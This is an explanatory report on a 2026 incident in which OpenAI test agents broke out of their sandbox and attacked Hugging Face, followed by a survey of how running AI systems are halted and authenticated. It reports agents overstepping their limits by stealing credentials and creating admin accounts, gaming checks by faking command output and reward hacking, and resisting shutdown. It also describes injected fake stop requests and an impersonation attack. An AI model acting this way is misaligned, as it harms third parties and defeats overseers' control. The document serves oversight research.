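Objections had more effect when agents raised them with each other. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent, which was probably also taking part in the attack, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the plan. The first agent had waited for an answer, so the objection had suspensive effect. But waiting was only a custom among the agents, and they followed it unevenly. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going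 ahead with a riskier plan.

The same custom could also lead an agent to set aside its doubts. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent, which had no authority to approve this, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

The agents wrote down all of these doubts in fairly plain English during the attack. A human reading them would have had good reason to intervene, but nobody was reading the agents' reasoning during these tests.

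Neither investigation describes an employee objecting to the decision to continue on June 27 or to the restart on July 7. This is only weak evidence that nobody objected, because METR didn't examine the company's decisions and OpenAI published almost nothing about what its employees thought at the time.

### Incident response: the server and the model

OpenAI's responders recognised that the July outage involved a break-in, contained it, preserved evidence, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the package software, all by July 6. For a conventional attack, this would have been a fast and fairly thorough response.

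The repair dealt only with the server, but the agents' behaviour was also part of the problem. They had broken in while looking for help with tasks they couldn't complete. After the restart, OpenAI again gave agents tasks that no model had solved, along with access to a package server.

The research model had also been in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate software without seeing the original, but it exploited a flaw in the setup to copy the original and was rewarded. Rebuilding the server couldn't undo anything the model had learned this way.

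If OpenAI had treated the outage as evidence about the models, it would have read the agents' messages and reasoning before the restart. It had saved the old server's storage, so the messages were probably available. By June 26, agents were sharing ways to reach other systems, which would have suggested that blocking one route wouldn't be enough.

It would also have changed the restart conditions. OpenAI resumed testing once it had blocked the known flaw, apparently without checking whether the agents would look for another. A small, closely watched trial run could have shown whether they would. Agents regained internet access so soon after the restart that even a one-day trial might have caught them.

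OpenAI later had to deal with what the agents had left behind, which ending their runs would not have removed. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material for forging administrator credentials, which earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

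### Stops: who halted what

Several stops interrupted the agents before OpenAI shut down the research model. Most of these stops left part of the activity running, because the people who ordered them either didn't know how far the activity extended or controlled only part of it.

| Date in 2026 | Who stopped it | What stopped | What they didn't know | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 5 | OpenAI's responders | The package server until July 6, and some tests until July 7 | Leaders didn't know about the message board or why it mattered | The same model went back to the same kind of test |
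| July 12 | Nobody has said | Many agents at once, including the main coordinators | The cause is unknown | The remaining agents kept stealing data |
| July 13 | Hugging Face | The agents' access to its systems | Whose agents they were | The attack on OpenAI's own network |
| July 19 | OpenAI's responders | Active ExploitGym runs | That the agents had attacked Hugging Face | Other work using the same family of models |
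| July 20 to 29 | OpenAI | All ExploitGym runs, then the whole model family | They now knew about the link | OpenAI found and shut down one last version on July 29 |

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity on the message board then fell sharply. METR thinks an outside process probably killed the agents but doesn't know which one.

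OpenAI's timeline shows that over the next 24 hours, the remaining agents harvested more credentials, downloaded a private dataset and copied Hugging Face's source code. Accidentally halting the coordinators didn't end the attack because the other agents already had the access and instructions they needed.

Hugging Face's stop was more effective because it blocked the agents at their target. Hugging Face didn't have to know who was behind the attack to do this, but it had no control over the agents. Some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and waited for access to return. Others were already attacking OpenAI's network, which OpenAI didn't detect for another six days.

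On July 19, OpenAI was slow to act even after the alert. Its technical report describes the stop as coming "shortly after" responders investigated the alert, but the report's table of events puts the alert at 12:03 UTC and the first stops at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a system that stores passwords and keys. These included credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

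### Why production safeguards didn't cover the test

OpenAI runs ExploitGym to measure the most a model can do, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. The agents also ran without the products' standard instructions or the automated reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI was relying on the sandbox to contain the agents.

The missing safeguards probably made a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents using the instructions and software from its products were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. METR didn't assess these results.

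OpenAI turned off the classifiers to measure full ability, but that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since a monitor can read an agent's reasoning without restricting the agent. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many of its main training runs, but it hadn't extended these monitors to the evaluations involved in the incident.

According to OpenAI, the monitors it was using by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI adjusted the monitors it used to review the incident so that they would catch this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitors include the same adjustments, their success on this incident is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one.

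### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and network controls, changed how it trains models, and paused reinforcement learning (training with rewards) on its latest models intended for release. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The changes below affect human oversight most directly.

| Change | Status on August 26 | What OpenAI left open |
|---|---|---|
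| Central incident response | OpenAI was adding rules for misbehaving models to its incident response plan | Which behaviour counts as severe, and who may stop or restart a test |
| Monitoring of model reasoning | Required for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Whether it will catch new kinds of misbehaviour |
| Response times | A goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes; for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm | How responders would quickly identify every run they need to pause |
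| Automatic shutdown | Still in development | How long the system will wait for a person, and which alerts will trigger it |

The pause rule is the most important of these changes because it reverses the default. On June 27, staff confirmed the alert was real and let the test run. Under the new rule, a real alert of the highest severity should lead to a pause. Whether this would have changed the June decision depends on the severity rules OpenAI was still writing, since a responder could have classed agents probing the network as minor.

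The one-hour limit on notification and investigation would have led to a pause by about 13:03 on July 19, even if staff had used the full hour. That was well before agents read the 956 secrets. But staff didn't connect the alert to ExploitGym until later, so they wouldn't have known which test to pause. OpenAI is therefore developing tools that can halt all tests of a given type at once.

Stopping agents within an hour can still be too slow. On July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35, the server exposed secrets three minutes later, and by 05:04 the stolen credentials were on the message board. Only an automatic shutdown could have reliably stopped the agents within those 29 minutes.

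The new system also depends heavily on trustworthy records. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of their own commands, mostly as small tests of how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its monitors. The two findings may concern different runs or different logs, but nobody has publicly reconciled them. California's lawsuit also cites an October report in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

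### Security, training or ignored warnings?

One explanation is that the incident was mainly a security failure. The agents shared credentials, and they could reach the internet through a server that OpenAI had connected to it. If the sandbox had contained them, they might still have tried to cheat, but they could not have attacked another company. The weakness of this view is that it relies on the next sandbox containing models that found several previously unknown flaws in this one. OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully reliable.

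*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats its problem as "mostly prosaic" and criticises the report for quoting essentially no reasoning from models or employees. OpenAI's shorter account does quote the models, but neither document shows what OpenAI's employees were thinking.

A second explanation is that training made the models inclined to cheat and work around restrictions. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings and shared data with each other more often as one of the training runs behind the research model progressed. This is evidence of a connection, but it comes from OpenAI's own analysis, and METR had no mandate to investigate the causes in training. Harmful behaviour dropped sharply under OpenAI's product instructions, which suggests that the setting also mattered a great deal.

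Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, thinks that giving the models roughly 200 impossible tasks essentially triggered the incident. OpenAI and METR both describe agents trying to cheat on a test, but they differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions online, while METR concludes that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's figures come from an AI classification of 100 agents, which the investigators had no time to check carefully.

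OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The combination of impossible tasks and new flaws may have been unusual, but the behaviour wasn't new. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the third explanation, that OpenAI failed to act on what it knew. This explanation of the oversight failure fits the record best. Staff had two weeks between the June 27 alert and the attack on Hugging Face, and no customer depended on the test. But a stop on June 27 might only have delayed the incident. OpenAI halted tests in early July, and the agents broke out again after it restarted the tests. A successful response would have needed both a stop and a restart condition that covered the models.

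The published evidence supports the order of events and shows that many agents recognised the attack as out of scope. It can't show why staff let the test continue on June 27, who approved the restart and what they knew, or whether different training would have prevented the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside investigation to July 7–13. METR gives June 26 as the formal start date, but it saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. Whichever start date is correct, METR couldn't independently examine the period in which OpenAI received its warnings.

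California's lawsuit may reveal some of this. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from them. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and claimed that it was one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

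No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the case goes ahead, the court could require OpenAI to produce internal messages about the June 27 decision and the July restart, which would be the most direct evidence of what its staff could have foreseen.

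## How a running AI system is halted

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each halted part of the agents' activity while another part carried on. Anyone who orders a stop needs to know what it will halt, what it will leave running and what damage it could cause. Designers of industrial machinery have dealt with these questions for much longer than AI developers, and their standards distinguish several kinds of stop.

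### Stop categories in machinery

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops on machines, such as the familiar red button. It requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop "shall override all other functions", in the wording Perez quotes, and releasing the button must not restart the machine.

What the machine does next depends on the stop category, which another standard, IEC 60204-1, defines:

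- Category 0 cuts the power immediately, and the machine coasts to a halt.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, isn't always the fastest. A heavy spinning drum may take minutes to coast to rest, whereas under category 1 its motor can brake it before the power is cut. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because both end with the power off, and a machine that still has power could move again if its controls failed.

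Each category has a rough equivalent in software. Killing the program that runs an agent resembles category 0. It works at once but may leave a payment half made. In the equivalent of category 1, the control software finishes or reverses the current step and then removes the agent's access to its tools. A pause resembles category 2. The agent stops acting but keeps its memory and passwords so it can resume. Pausing suits a disputed expense claim. In an emergency, the agent should also lose its passwords, so that it can't act if the pause fails.

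### Why a chemical plant stops in sequence

Suppose two chemicals react in a tank and give off heat. One pump adds the chemicals and another circulates cooling water. Cutting power to both pumps would stop the cooling while the chemicals already in the tank kept reacting. The heat would speed up the reaction, and the pressure could burst the tank. Operators therefore stop adding chemicals first and keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down.

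Perez describes several layers of protection in a plant, starting with the operator's response to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a safe state once a measurement crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment deal with whatever the automatic system misses. Engineers commonly design the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards its safe state.

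Any of these layers can fail. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar fault, and a gas release killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that can edit the software meant to stop it creates a similar weakness.

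The order of shutdown steps matters in software too. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 employees' records to a new payroll system and someone halts it after 6,000. If both systems then run the monthly payroll, some people may be paid twice and others not at all. The operator should first suspend the payroll run, then stop the transfer, and then decide whether to complete or reverse it.

The halted system also has to stay safe. In July 2013, a crew member parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it. The train stayed put only because a running locomotive supplied its air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Likewise, stopping an agent that controls the cooling in a vaccine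 store is safe only if something else keeps the vaccines cold.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six sites at which someone can halt a running agent. No single one of them stops everything.

| Site | What a halt achieves | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model issues no new instructions | Instructions it has already issued | Developer |
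| Tool interfaces | The agent loses access to a tool | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The agent's program stops | The model, for its other users; a new copy of the program on another server | Deployer or cloud provider |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The agent's program, with tool calls already issued | Developer |
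| Compute hardware | The model loses the processors it needs | Chips already in use, since export controls restrict buying them, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The equipment goes off | Effects elsewhere, and any copy in another building | Electricity company or data centre |

Suppose an employer notices that its expense agent is filing duplicate claims. If the employer asks the model's developer to suspend the employer's account, the model stops producing output for the agent, but the agent's program still submits the 20 claims already in its queue. If the employer instead cuts the agent's access to the expense software, the software refuses those claims, but the agent might email them to a clerk. Shutting down the program's server would stop the agent from submitting or emailing the claims, unless a scheduler started a new copy elsewhere.

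None of these measures recovers money the company has already paid out. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot" of stopping. Messages, payments and changed records stay as they are no matter where the system is halted. The OpenAI incident also revealed a place to intervene that is missing from the list, the channel the agents used to communicate. Closing that channel would have left each agent running but made it harder for them to share stolen credentials.

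The last two sites are the least developed as controls. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building chips that need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. Railways used a similar rule in 1898, when a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then saw no signal had to treat the absence as a danger signal. Stopping by default protects against a stop command that never arrives, but a fault or an attack on the messages could shut down every service that depends on those chips.

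Cutting the power raises legal and practical problems. It can damage the logs, and it stops everything else in the building. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND tells Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. Such measures depend on knowing where the system is running, which Hugging Face didn't know when it cut off OpenAI's agents.

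### Narrow and broad stops

The best place to halt an AI system depends on the incident. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that most levels at which a system can be halted offer both narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

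If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can block that account or address without other customers noticing. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its developer's knowledge may require different companies to take several broader measures. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking, before ordering a stop, where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result.

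The least disruptive measure is the right choice only if the responder knows how far the activity extends. Otherwise, it may be better to start with a broad stop and narrow it as the responder learns more. If an employer doesn't know whether one expense agent or all of them are filing duplicates, pausing them all for an hour does little harm. Pausing every agent in a hospital could do far more, so the hospital would need to work out in advance which ones it can safely stop together.

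### An orderly stop, step by step

When a deployer controls its agent's program, an orderly stop has five steps: blocking new actions, revoking credentials, dealing with pending work, saving the logs and checking that the agent has stopped.

Pressing "cancel" may not be enough to block new actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six widely used frameworks, the ready-made software that developers use to build agents. None fully met what operators would expect, which is that a run has no further effects once they pause or cancel it.

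The most common failure occurred when an agent started more than one action at once. Suppose it requests a payment and an email in a single step, and the payment needs approval. All five frameworks that could ask for approval beforehand paused the payment but let the email go out. Khan also found that some actions took effect after the operator had seen the run cancelled, and others finished after a reported timeout. Resuming a paused run sometimes repeated a completed action, so an expense agent could file the same claim twice.

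These tests show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. When real models drove the unmodified software, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. But on more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't appear. Khan's solution is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. It blocked all the failures in his tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

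The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. The agent may have passed some of its access to sub-agents, agents it started to do part of the work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents.

This can cut off too many agents or too few. Suppose the expense agent and a separate audit agent have both authorised a third agent to read receipts. Revoking everything below the expense agent would also disable the receipt reader, although the audit agent still needs it. *VERA* (2026) offers an exact rule. List every agent that the original authority reaches through the chain of permissions, remove the permission in question, and list them again. The agents that appear only on the original list should lose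 their access. In symbols, if *G* is the network of permissions and *e* is the one to withdraw, the agents to cut off are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

where the backslash means "without". The receipt reader stays on both lists and keeps working. That is the right result for an ordinary change of permissions. In an emergency, the receipt reader may already hold bad instructions from the expense agent, so it may be safer to suspend it too.

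Revoking a credential also doesn't remove the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised agent may stay registered and trusted by other systems, which leaves a dormant threat. If the agent will not be used again, the operator should delete its registration and remove it from every access list. The operator also has to replace any passwords the agent could have copied. In July, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

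The operator has to decide whether to cancel each piece of pending work, complete it or hand it to a person. Some of this work is easy to miss. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that by default wakes its agent every 30 minutes to check for anything that needs attention. OpenClaw can also run scheduled tasks in separate sessions, so ending the agent's current conversation would not stop the checks or the scheduled tasks.

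Letting the agent finish its own work may be quickest, but it gives the agent more time to cause harm. Letting it finish is reasonable if the operator is stopping it for routine maintenance. If the agent has misbehaved, a person or a simple program should finish the work, using separate credentials with narrow permissions.

As in any incident response, the operator should save the logs before deleting anything. Copying them continuously to a separate server keeps them safe even if someone has to cut the power. The operator may then have to clean up more than the agent's memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change themselves as they work, also lists summaries of that memory, saved plans, permissions and files the agent shared with others. If the operator deletes a bad instruction but not a summary that repeats it, the agent may misbehave again after a restart.

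Finally, the operator has to check that the agent has actually stopped. The agent's report isn't enough, because in several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The operator can try the old credentials to confirm that other systems refuse them, search for copies on other servers, and watch for new actions. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes may do nothing for five minutes even if it hasn't been stopped, so a short watch is weak evidence. OpenAI found another version of its research model to shut down on July 29, nine days after it began shutting down the whole family.

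### Whether agent products offer a stop

Not all commercial agents have a documented stop feature. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public documentation for 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found a way to pause or stop the agent described for 20. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented stop feature: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

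A business will probably hesitate longer to halt one agent if it has to stop them all. Staufer and colleagues also found browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet, that users couldn't easily interrupt or redirect once a task had begun.

The index relies on documents, so it may miss stop buttons that developers never described or have added since. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the documented features, and Khan's results suggest that some of them would let actions take effect after someone presses stop. A buyer could check this in a test account by starting several harmless actions at once, pressing stop and counting how many still take effect.

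### What delay costs

Harm continues until the stop takes hold, and a simple formula estimates how much:

*H* = *n* × *h* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

Here *H* is the harm before the halt, *n* is the number of actions per minute and *h* is the average loss per action. The three delays, in minutes, are the times needed to detect the problem (*t*₁), decide to stop (*t*₂) and carry out the stop (*t*₃).

The stockbroker Knight Capital provides a well-documented example from before AI agents, described in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, where the update accidentally activated an old, unused function. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, that function kept sending orders without registering that the market had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight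 made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million.

That is about 89,000 trades a minute at an average loss of $115 each, or roughly $10 million a minute. If Knight had halted the system after five minutes, it would have lost about $51 million by the same formula. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of the shares.

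All three delays contributed. Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, Knight had no adequate procedures for such an incident, so its technicians searched for the cause while the system kept trading. They then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. Stopping all automated trading first would not have required them to find the cause.

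Knight could also have reduced the harm per minute. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. A rate limit or spending limit on an AI agent likewise reduces *n* or *h*, which gives people more time to act.

The US Market Access Rule, already in force in 2012, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule and related ones. EU rules in force since 2018 go further, requiring algorithmic trading firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so they can stop one without stopping the rest. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within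 five seconds of the event.

Trading venues need a kill function as well, so that they can stop a firm's orders if the firm can't. But cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. A kill function would have ended Knight's buying and selling, but the firm would still have owned billions of dollars' worth of shares it didn't want.

The formula also shows when a stop should be automatic. If an alarm like Knight's were real only one time in ten, waiting five minutes for a person to confirm it would still cost about $5 million on average, probably much more than pausing trading for five minutes. A person has plenty of time to check an alarm about an agent that files three expense claims an hour.

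However, harm doesn't always grow at a steady rate. On July 19, the agents at OpenAI read the 956 secrets well over an hour after the alert, so an uneventful first hour is weak evidence that a delay is safe.

### Whether models accept a stop

In tests, some models have sabotaged their own shutdown so they could finish their task, even when explicitly told to allow it. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran over 100,000 trials on 13 models, and that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which normally has more authority than a user's message, made most models more likely to resist.

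*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the evidence that some models resist shutdown is weaker than it looks. The models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. No significant harm depended on the outcome, and the results for most of the other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

A benchmark with more realistic situations produced a lower figure. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 21 agents everyday scenarios that contained no malicious instructions and had another model judge their behaviour. Perez reports that the agents misbehaved 15.8% of the time when the motive was resisting shutdown, among the lowest rates for the motives tested, and 26% when it was avoiding effort. The 97% and 15.8% figures measure different behaviour in different models, so the gap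 doesn't show that resistance has declined.

Newer models do better when they can check that a request to stop is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of software tasks and measured how each model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a control program to check the request's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three sets of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B.

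At a rate of 0.3%, about four out of 1,200 agents, the number on OpenAI's message board, would carry on after such a request. Some models continued even after the check confirmed that the request was genuine, often to finish the task. After a warning that its budget was running out, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix" first.

In most of the failures on standard benchmark tasks, the models issued the next command without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed these failures.

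Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without the signature check and hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the models read as part of their work. The table shows the results for one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored a real stop, with signature check | Ignored a real stop, without it | Obeyed a fake stop, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
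| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When models couldn't check whether a stop request was real, they tended either to ignore real requests or to obey fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the real requests but obeyed only one fake, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost every real request and most of the fakes.

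These tests cover only what a model does after a stop request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. The models were also pursuing goals from their instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training. Even when a model agrees to stop, its program, scheduled jobs and sub-agents may still be running.

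### Why the stop should sit outside the model

A stop request in a prompt is only one influence on what a model does next. Developers can train models to give it more weight, but in theory this can still fail. Suppose training penalises a model 1,000 points for ignoring a stop. If finishing a task is ever worth more than that, a model that maximises its score will ignore the stop. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can rule this out for every possible reward, so obeying a stop has to rank above every other goal. Real language models don't maximise a single score this neatly, but the argument shows why a strong preference for obeying isn't a guarantee.

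An operator can avoid this difficulty by halting the agent's program instead, as long as the stop control runs where the agent can't change it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the chip company NVIDIA has designed a monitor that runs separately from the agent's computer. NVIDIA states that when an agent tries to leave its permitted area, the monitor can isolate it within milliseconds. That nearly eliminates the delay, but only for behaviour the monitor recognises. An agent misusing access it is supposed to have, like the expense agent, might never trigger the monitor.

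Training models to accept being stopped is useful because a cooperative agent can report its unfinished work and list its scheduled jobs, which makes an orderly stop easier. But the operator should be able to halt the agent without its cooperation.

### Authenticating a stop command

A system that stops for anyone is also easy to sabotage. Shapira and colleagues invited 20 researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts, stored files and access to a chat service. One researcher changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent detected the deception in a channel they had already used, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and followed his instructions to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrator privileges.

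A digital signature would have prevented this. The owner signs each stop command with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. Each signed command includes the time and a serial number, so the system can reject a real command that an attacker has recorded and sent again later.

The control program should check the signature itself. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, checking was optional, and on Terminal-Bench few of the responses that dismissed a request as suspicious had used the check. Perez adds that the control program must also verify that the sender has the authority to order that particular stop. A clerk might have the authority to pause the expense agent but not to delete its memory. The organisation should decide who has that authority.

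Strict authentication can also be dangerous, because the person who sees the problem may lack the credentials to stop the system. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat when the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. Escalators avoid this problem by letting anyone press the stop button, but open access invites misuse. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018.

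The proof required to stop a system should depend on how much harm a false command could do. Turning off an oven is almost always safe, so an oven run by an AI agent should have a physical switch that anyone can use and the agent can't override. A command that shuts down a hospital's agents or deletes their data could hurt people, so it should require a signature and perhaps a second person's approval. Where harm is growing quickly, a deployer can let anyone trigger a brief pause but require a signed command to extend it or shut the system down completely.

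## Who may stop a system inside an organisation, and why available stops go unused

A digital signature can prove who sent a stop command, but the organisation first has to decide whose commands count. If it authorises too few people, whoever sees the harm has to wait for someone else to act, but if it authorises too many, mistaken stops can become a problem. Even people with the authority and means to stop a system often don't do so.

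### Four questions about a stop

Perez uses four questions to compare stops across industries. In full, they are:

- What can someone stop, at what point, how fast, and with what risk of causing other harm?
- Who may stop it, under what conditions, and against whose objection?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people start, check or dispute a stop?

Someone can have good evidence of a danger without the organisation's rules counting it as knowledge. For example, a plant's rules might allow a shutdown when gas escapes but accept only a certified engineer's word that it has. If a cleaner smelled gas, nobody would have to act on that evidence.

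OpenAI could halt the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but by late August it hadn't published who could order a halt or on what evidence. Its leaders also hadn't known what one team knew about the agents' message board.

### Anyone present, an operator or a committee

An organisation can give the authority to stop a system to anyone present, to a qualified operator or to a senior committee. The first two columns below give Perez's answers for escalators and chemical plants, and the committee column describes how AI companies usually make their largest safety decisions.

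| | Anyone present | Qualified operator | Senior committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Escalator rider | Person in charge of a refinery unit | An AI company's chief executive and safety officer |
| What they can stop | One machine, at once | All or part of a process, in a safe order | A whole product or training programme |
| Evidence they use | Danger they can see | Instrument readings and preset limits | Test results and reports, weighed against benefits |
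| Whose knowledge counts | Everyone's | Trained staff's | That of experts and managers who can reach the committee |
| Main weakness | Mistaken or malicious stops | One person may be absent, overloaded or reluctant | Slow, and may gain from carrying on |

Letting anyone stop a machine works when the danger is easy to see and stopping is fairly safe. Stopping even an escalator isn't completely safe. A sudden halt can injure riders, so for ordinary halts engineers use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually. When anyone can press the button, it is also hard to find out afterwards who did.

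Systems that have to stop in a set order, such as a chemical plant or an agent moving payroll records, need a trained operator. But few AI systems have anyone who controls the whole system, as a refinery operator controls a whole unit, because developers and deployers each control only part of it.

A committee can consider effects that nobody on the spot can see, such as how many hospitals depend on a model, but it relies on others to tell it what is happening. Perez warns that the people best placed to recognise a danger may have no power to act, and that those who profit from the system may have little reason to interrupt it.

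The passenger alarm on current British trains combines two of these arrangements, stop authority and escalation. Pulling it at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. A hospital could similarly let any member of staff press a button to pause an agent that drafts letters, while the same button on an agent that orders blood supplies would page the person on call.

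Authority can also depend on how long the stop lasts. An organisation might let anyone pause an agent for ten minutes, let the on-call engineer extend the pause to a day, and let only a committee withdraw the agent permanently. The short pause should end automatically unless someone extends it, because staff would hesitate to start one if every pause needed a committee's approval to end.

### Refusing work and stopping work

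Workplace safety law has long dealt with employees who see a danger that their managers don't, and it gives them two powers. A right to refuse lets an employee decline a dangerous task. Stop-work authority goes further and lets an employee halt other people's work without first asking a manager.

The leading American case on refusing unsafe work began in 1974 at a Whirlpool factory. Two workers refused to crawl out onto a screen from which a co-worker had fallen, according to *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, a fact sheet from the Communications Workers of America union. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and reasonably believe that no less drastic alternative exists.

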